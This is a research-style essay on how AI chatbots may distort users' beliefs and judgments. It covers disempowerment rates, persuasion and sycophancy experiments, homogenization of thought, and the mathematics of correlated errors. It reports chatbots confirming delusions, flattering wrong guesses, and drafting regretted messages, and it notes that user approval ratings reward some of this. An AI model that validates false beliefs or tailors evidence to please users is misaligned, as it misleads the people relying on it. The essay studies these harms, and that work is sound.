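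Reality distortion potential is the risk that the user comes away with false beliefs. It is mild when a reply leaves a small factual error uncorrected, moderate when the reply validates a questionable belief, and severe when the reply confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. Value judgment distortion potential arises when users hand their moral judgments to the model, and ranges from occasionally asking its opinion to relying on it systematically. Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions and actions that depend on their values, and ranges from minor questions about when to send a message to decisions across many parts of their lives.

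| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, share of conversations | Moderate or severe conversations examined in depth | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 7,883 | none detected |
| Action | at least 0.01%, but less than for value judgment | 13,172 | 0.018% |

If the classifier flagged only the conversations examined in depth as moderate or severe, they would make up about 0.5 percent of the sample for reality, 0.5 percent for value judgment, and 0.9 percent for action. Moderate cases would then be several times as common as severe ones.

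The risk is concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 percent of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. Relationship advice is also much harder to check than code.

In the conversations with reality distortion potential, the model most often validated what the user already believed, in emphatic language, and the user built on the reply. The model rarely invented false claims outright. In the severe cases, users brought suspicions of surveillance or claims to be prophets, and the model confirmed them. Some users then acted on such beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most of them expressed no regret. By contrast, some people who had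 sent partners or relatives messages that the model drafted soon said the words hadn't been their own.

These rates depend heavily on the AI rater, Claude Opus 4.5. Its ratings were within one level of a human rating in more than 95 percent of cases, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates moderate from severe. It also rated conversations with closely related models, so it may have missed errors that it would have made itself.

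In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgments had been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would therefore penalise some of the harm that users notice but also reward some that they don't.

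However, the people who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite distorting replies. Its choices didn't much change how common these replies were, so this program apparently wasn't driving the problem or correcting it.

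Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic's release of new models shortly before then may have contributed, as may a change in which users gave ratings or a greater willingness among users to confide. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

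### From a rate to a number of conversations

A small rate can still produce a large number. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the measured rate for severe reality distortion potential, the calculation is:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

By the same method, 48,000 conversations a day would contain signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The first figure doesn't include all of these conversations, because the researchers also looked for such signs in moderate cases.

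Neither product measures how many people AI misled, because one person may account for many of the conversations and some users would have held the same beliefs without a chatbot. The rates come from one week on one company's service, and they could be much higher or lower for another model with different users.

Rates this low are also very sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the 76,000 would be false alarms. But signs of actual distortion are probably undercounted, since people who are misled may never realise it, and those who do may not return to tell the chatbot.

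The product also combines very different errors, from suspicions about a neighbour to belief in a divine mission. Seventy-six thousand private delusions would be a serious harm, but a different one from the same number of people making the same mistake about a public matter.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects outside experiments

Participants in persuasion experiments were paid for their attention. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they earned about £12 an hour, and half of the conversations on policy lasted 14 minutes or more. The team acknowledges, citing Chen and colleagues, that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. But payment doesn't fully explain why participants kept talking. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they could have left after two exchanges and kept their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. People also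 use chatbots every day without being paid, though seldom to hear the case for a policy they oppose.

Sceptics can point to a long record of persuasion attempts that had little effect. In a 2020 paper on 59 randomised experiments, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that political advertisements had small effects whatever the message or audience. Nyhan and colleagues argue that existing attitudes and limited attention have always made lasting changes of opinion rare, and AI does not obviously remove either obstacle. Tappin, who worked on both sets of persuasion experiments, argues that in mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

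A rough calculation supports that argument. Suppose 5 percent of a population each had one conversation with a model arguing for a policy. If their opinions of the policy shifted by 12.9 points, the population's average would move by about 0.65 points. After the fading measured in September 2026, about 0.1 points would remain.

Yet Tappin's argument also gives a reason to worry about a model with more than a billion weekly users. If reach matters more than skill, a slight bias in that model could have more influence than a skilled propagandist with a small audience. But users would encounter the bias only if they discussed a subject it affects, so it would probably reach far fewer people than use the model.

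Competing messages should weaken the effect further. In the experiments nobody argued the other side, and Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them looking up the invented charities. Outside the experiments, people can search the web, read a newspaper or ask a friend. They may trust that friend more than any chatbot, whereas the human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers. Rival campaigns can also use AI, and some of their influence would then cancel out. This protection depends on the competing messages coming from other sources. If both campaigns use the same company's model, the company can favour one of them by choosing which positions the model will argue for.

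People might also learn to discount messages from AI, but there is little sign of this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Most of the evidence is people's own reports of their opinions, which may reflect a wish to please the researchers. Rating an opinion on a slider also commits people to nothing, and the small or undetectable changes in donations and purchases in the DeepMind study suggest that people's beliefs can change without a matching change in what they do. Similarly, earlier work by the Oxford team found that information-dense conversations, which work best on attitudes, were less effective at getting people to take political action.

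Two findings weigh against this objection. Participants in the fourth experiment gave away money they could have kept, although the sums were at most £1. An effect on opinions was also still detectable after five to ten months, which is hard to explain as politeness towards a researcher.

The sceptics' best evidence is still that six sevenths of the AI's effect had faded by the follow-up. But the follow-up came after brief experimental conversations, whereas many people return to the same assistant every week. Repeated conversations might renew the effect before it fades or add to it, or people might tire of the same arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research. A provider could test it by asking a holdout group and other users the same questions after several months.

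## Does one model make its users' judgments more alike?

A sycophantic model can make users' views diverge by agreeing with each of them, but a model with a fixed bias moves all users towards the same conclusion, whatever they thought before.

Suppose two people rate a proposed tax at 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). A model that favours the tax with every user moves each person halfway towards 90. They end at 60 and 80, so both now support the tax and the gap between them has halved. A sycophantic model moves each person ten points further in the direction they already lean, to 20 and 80, and the gap grows from 40 to 60.

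In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues distinguish two dangers, belief homogenization and belief reinforcement. Their worry about homogenization is that people who rely on similar models will describe problems in the same terms and consider the same few responses. They do not expect AI to convert whole populations to one ideology. The two dangers could occur together, with sycophancy making the same people more certain of opposing answers.

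Sycophancy can also keep users' judgments alike if they start out alike. If nine in ten users already hold the same false belief, a model that agrees with each of them leaves the error as common as before and makes it harder to correct.

### Fixed tilts in voting advice and writing assistants

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with two online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 percent. If the authority tested all four equally often, the other three averaged about 48 percent, so the pattern probably wasn't confined to one product.

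Opinion polls gave the two parties just over a third of the vote, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*. That comparison is weak evidence of a tilt, because the test questions may not have reflected actual voters' views. The chatbots also almost never named some parties, such as the centre-right CDA, even when the user's input exactly matched the party's positions, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). This is stronger evidence because it compares the advice with the user's own positions.

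The chatbots tilted in two directions, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). They sent users who preferred a right-wing party to the PVV and users who preferred a left-wing one to GroenLinks-PvdA. The PVV accounted for 30 percent of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA for 25 percent. Such advice would make voters within each camp more alike and move the two camps apart. A measure of the distance between left and right would miss the loss of variety within each camp.

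The Dutch test measured what chatbots recommended, but nobody has shown how many voters followed the advice. Experiments with writing assistants come closer to measuring judgments. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues engineered an assistant to frame social media posts positively or negatively. People who wrote with it adopted its framing in their posts, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards its bias. The survey is better evidence of a change in judgment than the posts are, because a person might accept a suggested sentence only to save time.

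Jakesch and colleagues deliberately built in the tilt. A model can also tilt by default, as GPT-4o apparently did on feminism in the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues. Both experiments covered a narrow range of subjects, so the size of such tilts across everyday use is unknown.

### A sycophantic chatbot that drew choices together

If sycophancy pushes each user further in the direction they already lean, people who start on opposite sides should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,510 US adults. Each participant made ten decisions, picked at random from a set of 30. The set came from another team's earlier work, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not select tasks to suit a hypothesis. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on values or taste, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger,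 or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10 percent inflation.

Participants read each task and said which of two ways they were leaning. In a third of cases they then decided without help. In the others they first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. The suggested opening message stated their leaning, so the chatbot could agree with it. About half of these conversations used instructions that imitated an ordinary consumer chatbot, and the rest added an instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

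Even the ordinary version was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Another language model scored the conversations, and its scores correlated strongly with human assistants' scores on a random subset.

Conlon and Schwardmann then measured the gap between the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices in each task normally vary. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03. After a chat with the ordinary version, it was 0.22 smaller, a drop of roughly a fifth, with each side moving about a tenth of a standard deviation towards the other. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in most of them the result could be due to chance. Moral tasks did not differ detectably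 from other tasks, and neither did subjective ones.

In the more sycophantic version, 77 percent of the model's considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap stayed almost as wide as it had been without a chat. The added sycophancy therefore cancelled nearly all of the convergence, but it did not push participants further apart.

The result surprised specialists. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers, from fields including economics, psychology and computer science, to predict it. While 82.3 percent expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap, only 10 percent expected it to narrow the gap as much as it did. Six researchers predicted the full pattern, in which the chatbot narrows the gap even though its sycophancy tends to widen it.

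The most likely explanation is that participants learned something. A person who leans towards one option has often overlooked reasons for the other. The 38 percent of considerations that opposed a participant's leaning may therefore have influenced them more than the supporting ones, many of which they already knew. Participants may also have discounted the flattery. Extra time to think is a less likely cause, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer. Random noise could also move choices towards the middle, and may have done so in tasks with only two options, but it would not have made people more accurate.

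On tasks with a correct answer, errors after a chat with the ordinary version were smaller by 0.12 standard deviations. Convergence can make judgments better or worse. Suppose the correct tax bill is $10,000 and two people guess $8,000 and $12,000. After sound advice they might answer $9,500 and $10,500. If the model has misread the tax table, they might answer $12,500 and $13,500. Their guesses move closer together by the same amount in both cases, but the bad advice replaces two errors that would have cancelled out with two overestimates. The gain in accuracy suggests that the convergence was mostly beneficial in these tasks. Tasks that depend on values or taste have no correct answer, so convergence on them can't be checked this way.

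Participants also became more certain of their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. With the ordinary version, some of this added confidence was justified, because participants also made fewer errors. The more sycophantic version raised certainty further and reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

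The figure of 0.22 is also a limited measure of homogenization because it compares two group averages, so it does not show whether people who leaned the same way became more alike. It also cannot show a fixed tilt, because the two directions mean different things in different tasks. A tilt towards generosity in one task and towards caution in another could cancel out in the overall average.

The experiment covered single, short conversations, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity or ego. They found some reasons to expect similar results elsewhere. All 54 other models given the same opening messages were sycophantic, though about two thirds were less so than the ordinary version. The judgments of people who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those of people who used it less.

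### A chatbot that made people surer of wrong guesses

Advice can correct a mistaken leaning only if it includes evidence against it. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a model that picks examples to fit the user's guess would mislead even a perfectly rational person who believed the examples came from the world at large.

The test case is a game in which a player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and must find the rule behind them. Suppose a player gives a 60 percent chance to "the numbers rise by two" and 40 percent to "all the numbers are even". A sycophantic model offers 8-10-12, which fits both rules. If this sequence is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, which allows far fewer sequences, the odds in favour of that rule rise from 1.5 to 15, and the player's confidence in it rises from 60 to 94 percent. But if the true rule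 is "all the numbers are even", an example chosen without regard to the player's guess, such as 40-6-22, would refute the guess immediately.

Batista and Griffiths prove that, in a population of such players, the average belief in each possible rule does not change. Individuals become more certain of their initial guesses, and the population gets no closer to the truth. In this idealised case, sycophancy removes the doubt that might have led people to look for a better answer, but it does not bring them to a common one.

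They then ran the game with 557 people and GPT-5.1, using "all the numbers are even" as the rule. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the five groups.

| Sequences the chatbot offered | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
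| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. In a fifth group, which received warm praise but no specially chosen sequences, 11.8 percent found the rule. So flattering language was probably less of a problem than the choice of examples.

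Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better alone. Random sequences also left most participants without the answer, but those participants knew they didn't have it. A chatbot that tried to contradict the guess did not clearly lead more participants to the answer than one that tried to confirm it, since the difference could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths don't report how similar the wrong guesses were. Because many people make much the same guess from 2-4-6, an agreeable chatbot could have left many of them with the same mistake.

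### Why the sycophancy experiments disagree

Two further experiments, by Cheng and colleagues (2025) and Rathje and colleagues (2025), looked at personal conflicts and political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann and Batista and Griffiths both summarise them. The four experiments asked different questions:

| Experiment | Task | Outcome | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 economic and social decisions | Final choices | No chat | An ordinary chatbot drew opposing sides together |
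| Batista and Griffiths | Finding a hidden rule | Discovery and confidence | Chatbots with other instructions | An ordinary chatbot rarely led to discovery and raised confidence |
| Cheng and colleagues | Conflicts with other people | Stated willingness to repair the conflict | A chatbot told to avoid sycophancy | A sycophantic chatbot made people less willing and surer they were right |
| Rathje and colleagues | Four divisive political issues | Attitudes and certainty | Several chatbots, including a standard one | A sycophantic chatbot made attitudes more extreme; a standard one had no effect on them |

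The choice of comparison group could account for much of the disagreement. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the participants who decided without a chat, they would have compared only two chatbots and found that the more sycophantic one left opposing sides 0.18 standard deviations further apart. Readers might then have concluded that AI polarizes. Cheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison and showed that a sycophantic chatbot gives worse advice on quarrels than a less sycophantic one, but people might have been just as unwilling to apologise without any chatbot.

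The tasks also gave the models different amounts of control over the evidence. In the number game, participants learned about the rule only through the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had the full description of the decision, and the model could draw on general knowledge for counterarguments. In a quarrel, a model usually gets only the user's side, so it may have little basis for disputing it.

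It also matters which outcome a study measures, because choices and confidence can change separately. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who talked to the ordinary version of the chatbot chose more moderately but felt surer of themselves. Measuring only their confidence would have made that chatbot look more harmful than measuring their choices.

The experiments also disagree about whether users prefer sycophantic models. Participants in the studies by Cheng and Rathje trusted sycophantic models more or rated their answers more highly. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. Current models may already flatter people about as much as people like, in which case approval-based training would do little to increase the flattery.

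### Similar words and similar ideas

Much of the evidence for homogenization concerns text, which can become more alike even if people's judgments don't. Sourati and colleagues describe writing styles becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, but this may only be because more people let a model draft or polish their sentences.

Unscripted speech is harder to delegate to AI than writing. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) analysed 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. It tracked 20 words that chatbots tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". On a weighted average, these words became about 23 percent more frequent, while a comparison set of synonyms barely changed. "Surpass" more than doubled in frequency, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer.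 Speakers may have picked the words up from AI, or AI and speakers may both reflect a change that was already under way. Either way, speakers can change their vocabulary without changing their opinions.

Changes in what people write about are more informative. Sourati and colleagues review a study in which Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India to write about subjects such as food with help from a language model. The essays became more like those of American participants and lost references to local rituals and symbols. The writers may still have remembered the rituals, but readers would not learn about them from the essays.

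Ideas are even closer to judgments, because people can only choose among options that occur to them. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), also in the review, found that people using ChatGPT produced more ideas and more elaborate ones than people working without it, but the ideas were less varied in meaning. A user could reasonably feel more creative after such a session and would have no way of knowing that other users had received much the same suggestions.

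The models may be part of the cause. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces the variety of a model's style and expression. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that such training suppresses replies that score poorly for helpfulness or safety, and so favours uncontroversial ones. They expect companies to want more varied output for scientific research, but see little pressure for it in government offices, regulated industries or everyday conversation.

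Sourati and colleagues conclude that the documented losses of variety outweigh the evidence of gains. Their review has much stronger evidence about expression than about settled opinions, and they point out that nobody has followed people over years of reliance on these models. The review includes few direct measurements of opinion, among them the survey answers collected by Jakesch and colleagues.

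### When the model also learns from its users

People could converge on a false belief even if the model had no initial bias and didn't flatter anyone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns beliefs from people, repeats them to people, and then learns from the people it has influenced. The paper calls the result lock-in, meaning that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

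In their mathematical model, many users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each makes private measurements with random errors, and also hears an estimate from one shared AI, which combines the beliefs of all users. A user treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains that user's own earlier belief. The AI makes the same mistake about the user. Old evidence therefore gets counted again in every round, and everyone becomes more confident than the measurements justify. The group locks in to a false value if:

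number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. At 1 or below, everyone eventually reaches the true value. Above 1, random errors from early rounds grow faster than new measurements can correct them. With 100 users, having both weights above 0.1 is enough to cross this threshold.

Qiu and colleagues warn against taking the formula literally for an AI model with a billion users, where it seems to imply that almost any trust leads to disaster, because people tend to give less weight to each voice as a group grows. The formal model also leaves out conversation between users, people's fact-checking, and AI systems' sources of knowledge other than their users. The calculation shows how lock-in could happen, but it can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

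The team also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a political or social question. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised the group's opinions. In one run, opinions started in two opposing clusters and had almost all converged after 200 rounds. The researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority, so this is weak evidence about how people would behave.

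Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT models. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages and found sudden, lasting drops after the release of some new model versions. This fits the idea of a loop, since each new version had learned from more recent human data. But the analysis does not measure whether anyone held a false belief, or whether users agreed with one another, since people asking about the same tax can hold different views of it.

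Variety also rose over time in some cases, perhaps because users found more ways to use a versatile tool, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. A fall could likewise mean users had settled on fewer uses, without changing their minds.

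## Why does a shared error not average out across millions of people?

Making people's judgments more alike does not by itself mislead more of them on average. Suppose a million people each ask an assistant a question, and each has a 1 percent chance of coming away with a false answer. The expected number misled is 10,000 whether or not their errors are linked, because it is the sum of the individual chances.

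If each of a million people has a 1 percent chance of getting a false answer, the expected number of false answers is 10,000, but how far the actual number may be from that depends on how correlated the errors are. If the errors are independent, as if each person rolled their own hundred-sided die, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the expected number) is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so the actual number would almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. If the errors are perfectly correlated, as if one roll decided for everybody, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody gets a false answer and a 1 percent chance that all million people do.

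If a model answers 1 percent of questions falsely, someone who asks 100 questions gets about one false answer whether the errors are independent across users or perfectly correlated, so no single user could tell the difference. With independent errors, about 99 percent of people have the right answer to any given question and can correct the rest. With perfect correlation, everyone gets the same question wrong, so nobody has the right answer to correct the others.

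Correlated errors are worse than independent ones only where harm grows faster than the number of people misled. Suppose each of a million people has a 1 percent chance of getting a false answer. If each false answer costs $100, the expected cost is $1 million whether the errors are independent or perfectly correlated. Most failed flight bookings add up this way. A vote is different, because a false belief held by 1 percent of voters rarely changes the result. Independent errors would practically never mislead a majority of the million, but perfectly correlated errors would mislead all of them 1 percent of the time.

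Correlated errors sometimes reduce risk. Suppose an intruder can enter a company's network as soon as one of its 1,000 employees falls for a fake message, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so. A break-in is almost certain if the employees' errors are independent, but the chance falls to 1 percent if they are perfectly correlated.

### Failures that coincide

An error rate does not reveal whether the errors fall on the same cases. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure that does. They were concerned with people whom every decision-maker fails, such as an applicant whom every employer wrongly rejects. They call this outcome homogenization and measure it as:

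observed share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed people independently

If two systems each fail 10 percent of applicants independently, both will fail the same 1 percent, and the ratio of actual to expected shared failures is 1. If they fail exactly the same applicants, the ratio is 10. The same ratio could apply to judgments, with users in place of systems and false claims in place of applicants. It would then measure how many times more often than chance all users accept the same false claim.

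In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues trained separate models to predict different facts about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on different records from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical either way, but the models trained on the same records were generally wrong about the same people more often.

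Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. In detecting earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared image model, CLIP, had fewer coinciding failures than models trained only on those photographs. The researchers suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the collection. A shared component therefore doesn't guarantee shared failures, but users of one chatbot all consult the same finished model.

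### What averaging removes

Groups often correct individual errors by pooling judgments, for example in opinion polls, market prices and average ratings. How well this works depends on the correlation ρ between the errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly.

Suppose N people estimate a number, and each estimate has an error with variance σ² (the standard deviation squared). The variance of the sum includes σ² for each person and ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different people. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

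σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As the group grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but the first part stays at ρσ². A group of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For large groups this comes close to 1/ρ, so a million judges with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about 20 independent ones.

| Correlation | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000,000 judges |
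|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.05 between judges' errors would be hard to notice in a small group. Averaging ten such judges is about as accurate as averaging seven independent ones, but averaging a million is only about as accurate as averaging twenty independent ones.

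Suppose people estimate a tax bill, and their errors have a standard deviation of $2,000. If advice from a shared model accounts for 5 percent of the variance and the rest is independent from person to person, the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.05. The average of a million estimates would then typically miss by about $450, compared with about $2 if all the errors were independent.

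People who don't use the model help errors average out, but less than one might expect. If only half of the million are exposed and the other half make independent errors, the effective number of judges rises from about 20 to about 80. But somebody who knew which half was exposed could discard that half's estimates and have 500,000 independent judges.

The formula assumes that every pair of exposed users is equally correlated. In reality, correlations would vary with how much people rely on the model and what they ask. The result depends on the average correlation across all pairs, so a few very similar users have little effect in a large and varied population.

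### Shared bias

The calculation so far treats the shared error as random, so that it may be too high on one question and too low on the next. If a shared bias instead moves everyone's estimate by a fixed amount b, the expected squared error of the average becomes:

b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Averaging more estimates does not reduce an error they all share. If the model leads every user to underestimate a tax bill by $1,000, the average will be about $1,000 too low whether it combines a thousand estimates or a billion.

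Correlated errors and shared bias can be the same error, described before and after it occurs. Before a developer releases a model, nobody knows which way it will err on a particular question, so its error is a random quantity that users will share. Once the model gives everyone the same wrong answer, that error is a fixed bias for the question. Averaging over more users won't remove the bias, though opposite errors on other questions may offset it.

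Users can also share a bias when their opinions vary widely. If a model shifts everyone's estimate of a tax bill by $1,000 in the same direction, a survey will find as much disagreement as before. Measures of homogenization would miss this error, and so would a test that compared users only with one another. Finding it requires comparing users' estimates with the true tax bill or with the estimates of people who weren't exposed to the model.

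If sycophancy pushes some users' estimates up and others' down, the average may stay roughly where it was. Pooling the estimates could then still work well, though people who act on their own estimates would be worse off.

### When a majority turns wrong

A majority vote pools judgments without averaging numbers. The classic result about majority votes is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and the voters' errors are independent, then a larger group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right majority decision. As the group grows, the probability of a correct decision approaches 1.

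If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Very large groups will almost always be right even if some voters are more accurate than others, as long as the voters' average accuracy stays above 50 percent by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero as the group grows.

Now suppose a model misleads a share s of these voters, so that they are right only 30 percent of the time. The average becomes:

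0.6(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.6 − 0.3s

The average voter's chance of being right falls below one half once the model has misled more than a third of voters. In a large electorate the effect on the majority is abrupt, because size turns a slight average tendency to be right or wrong into near certainty. With a million voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if the model has misled 33 percent of them, and almost never if it has misled 34 percent. In a group of 101, misleading 34 percent would leave the majority with roughly even odds.

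More generally, if voters are right with probability p before exposure and q afterwards, the majority becomes wrong when the exposed share exceeds (p − 0.5) ÷ (p − q). A model that confuses people, so that they guess at random, cannot reverse a majority unless it reaches everyone. Where voters are barely better than chance, a much weaker influence is enough. If exposure lowers their accuracy from 52 percent to 47 percent, the threshold is 40 percent of voters.

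Accuracy nearly as low as 30 percent occurred in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, where approval-based training under one reward cut the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from 59.0 to 34.9 percent. That would put the threshold at about 37 percent. Because of the bugs that Chandna and colleagues found, these figures are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for predicting the effect of an ordinary chatbot. The jury theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, which excludes political choices that depend purely on taste.

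### A million jurors with the same evidence

Voters' errors can be correlated even under a secret ballot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who never influence each other can still err together because they share evidence, concepts or methods. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared theoretical assumptions and saw the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

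Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out how shared evidence affects Condorcet's theorem. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors provides no new information about who committed the crime. If the first ten jurors all reach the wrong verdict, the eleventh will probably do the same, because their mistakes suggest that the evidence is misleading.

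In this model, each juror interprets the evidence imperfectly, and the evidence itself may be misleading. A majority vote averages out the jurors' individual mistakes but does not correct for misleading evidence. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

For example, if the evidence is misleading in 10 percent of cases and each juror interprets it correctly 60 percent of the time, a single juror is right 58 percent of the time. A very large jury is right 90 percent of the time and can't do better. An outsider learns no more from a unanimous verdict by a million jurors than from a perfect reading of the evidence. Dietrich and List show that, depending on how much certainty the law requires, no number of jurors may be able to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

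A chatbot's answer can resemble this shared evidence, most closely when users have no other source. Courts restrict what jurors may consider, but a chatbot's users can also draw on their own experience, other people and other publications. The model may also give different users different answers. If all users believe the answers they get, the majority will be right when the model answers 70 percent of them correctly, but wrong when it answers only 40 percent correctly.

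The theorem still does not apply if we consider only people who received the same false answer. Their errors are independent again, since once we know what they all read, one person's mistake tells us little more about the next person's. But these people are more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension, because the circumstances one must hold fixed to make voters independent include some in which most of them are mistaken.

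### A better ranking that makes the group worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of a group's decisions even if it is more accurate than anything its users had before. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

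Suppose candidate A is worth 10 to either firm, B is worth 5, and C is worth nothing. The rankings come out in the following orders:

| Order | Private ranking | Shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 30% | 60% |
| A, C, B | 30% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 20% | 10% |
| B, C, A | 20% | 10% |

The shared ranking is fully correct twice as often as a private one, and it is also more accurate about every pair of candidates. Yet the two firms hire people worth 13.0 in total on average when both use the shared ranking, compared with 13.3 when both use private rankings, which err independently.

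A shared mistake about second place always hurts the second firm, because it hires C whenever the common list puts C second. With private lists, the second firm uses its own ranking of the remaining candidates, which may put C last. It is also more likely to find A still available, because the first firm's noisier ranking more often fails to put A first.

Neither firm has a reason to go back to its private ranking. The table shows what one firm gains on average:

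| This firm's choice | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Private ranking | 6.65 | 6.20 |
| Shared ranking | 7.50 | 6.50 |

Each firm gains by adopting the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and earn 6.50 each, although they would have earned 6.65 each if both had used private rankings.

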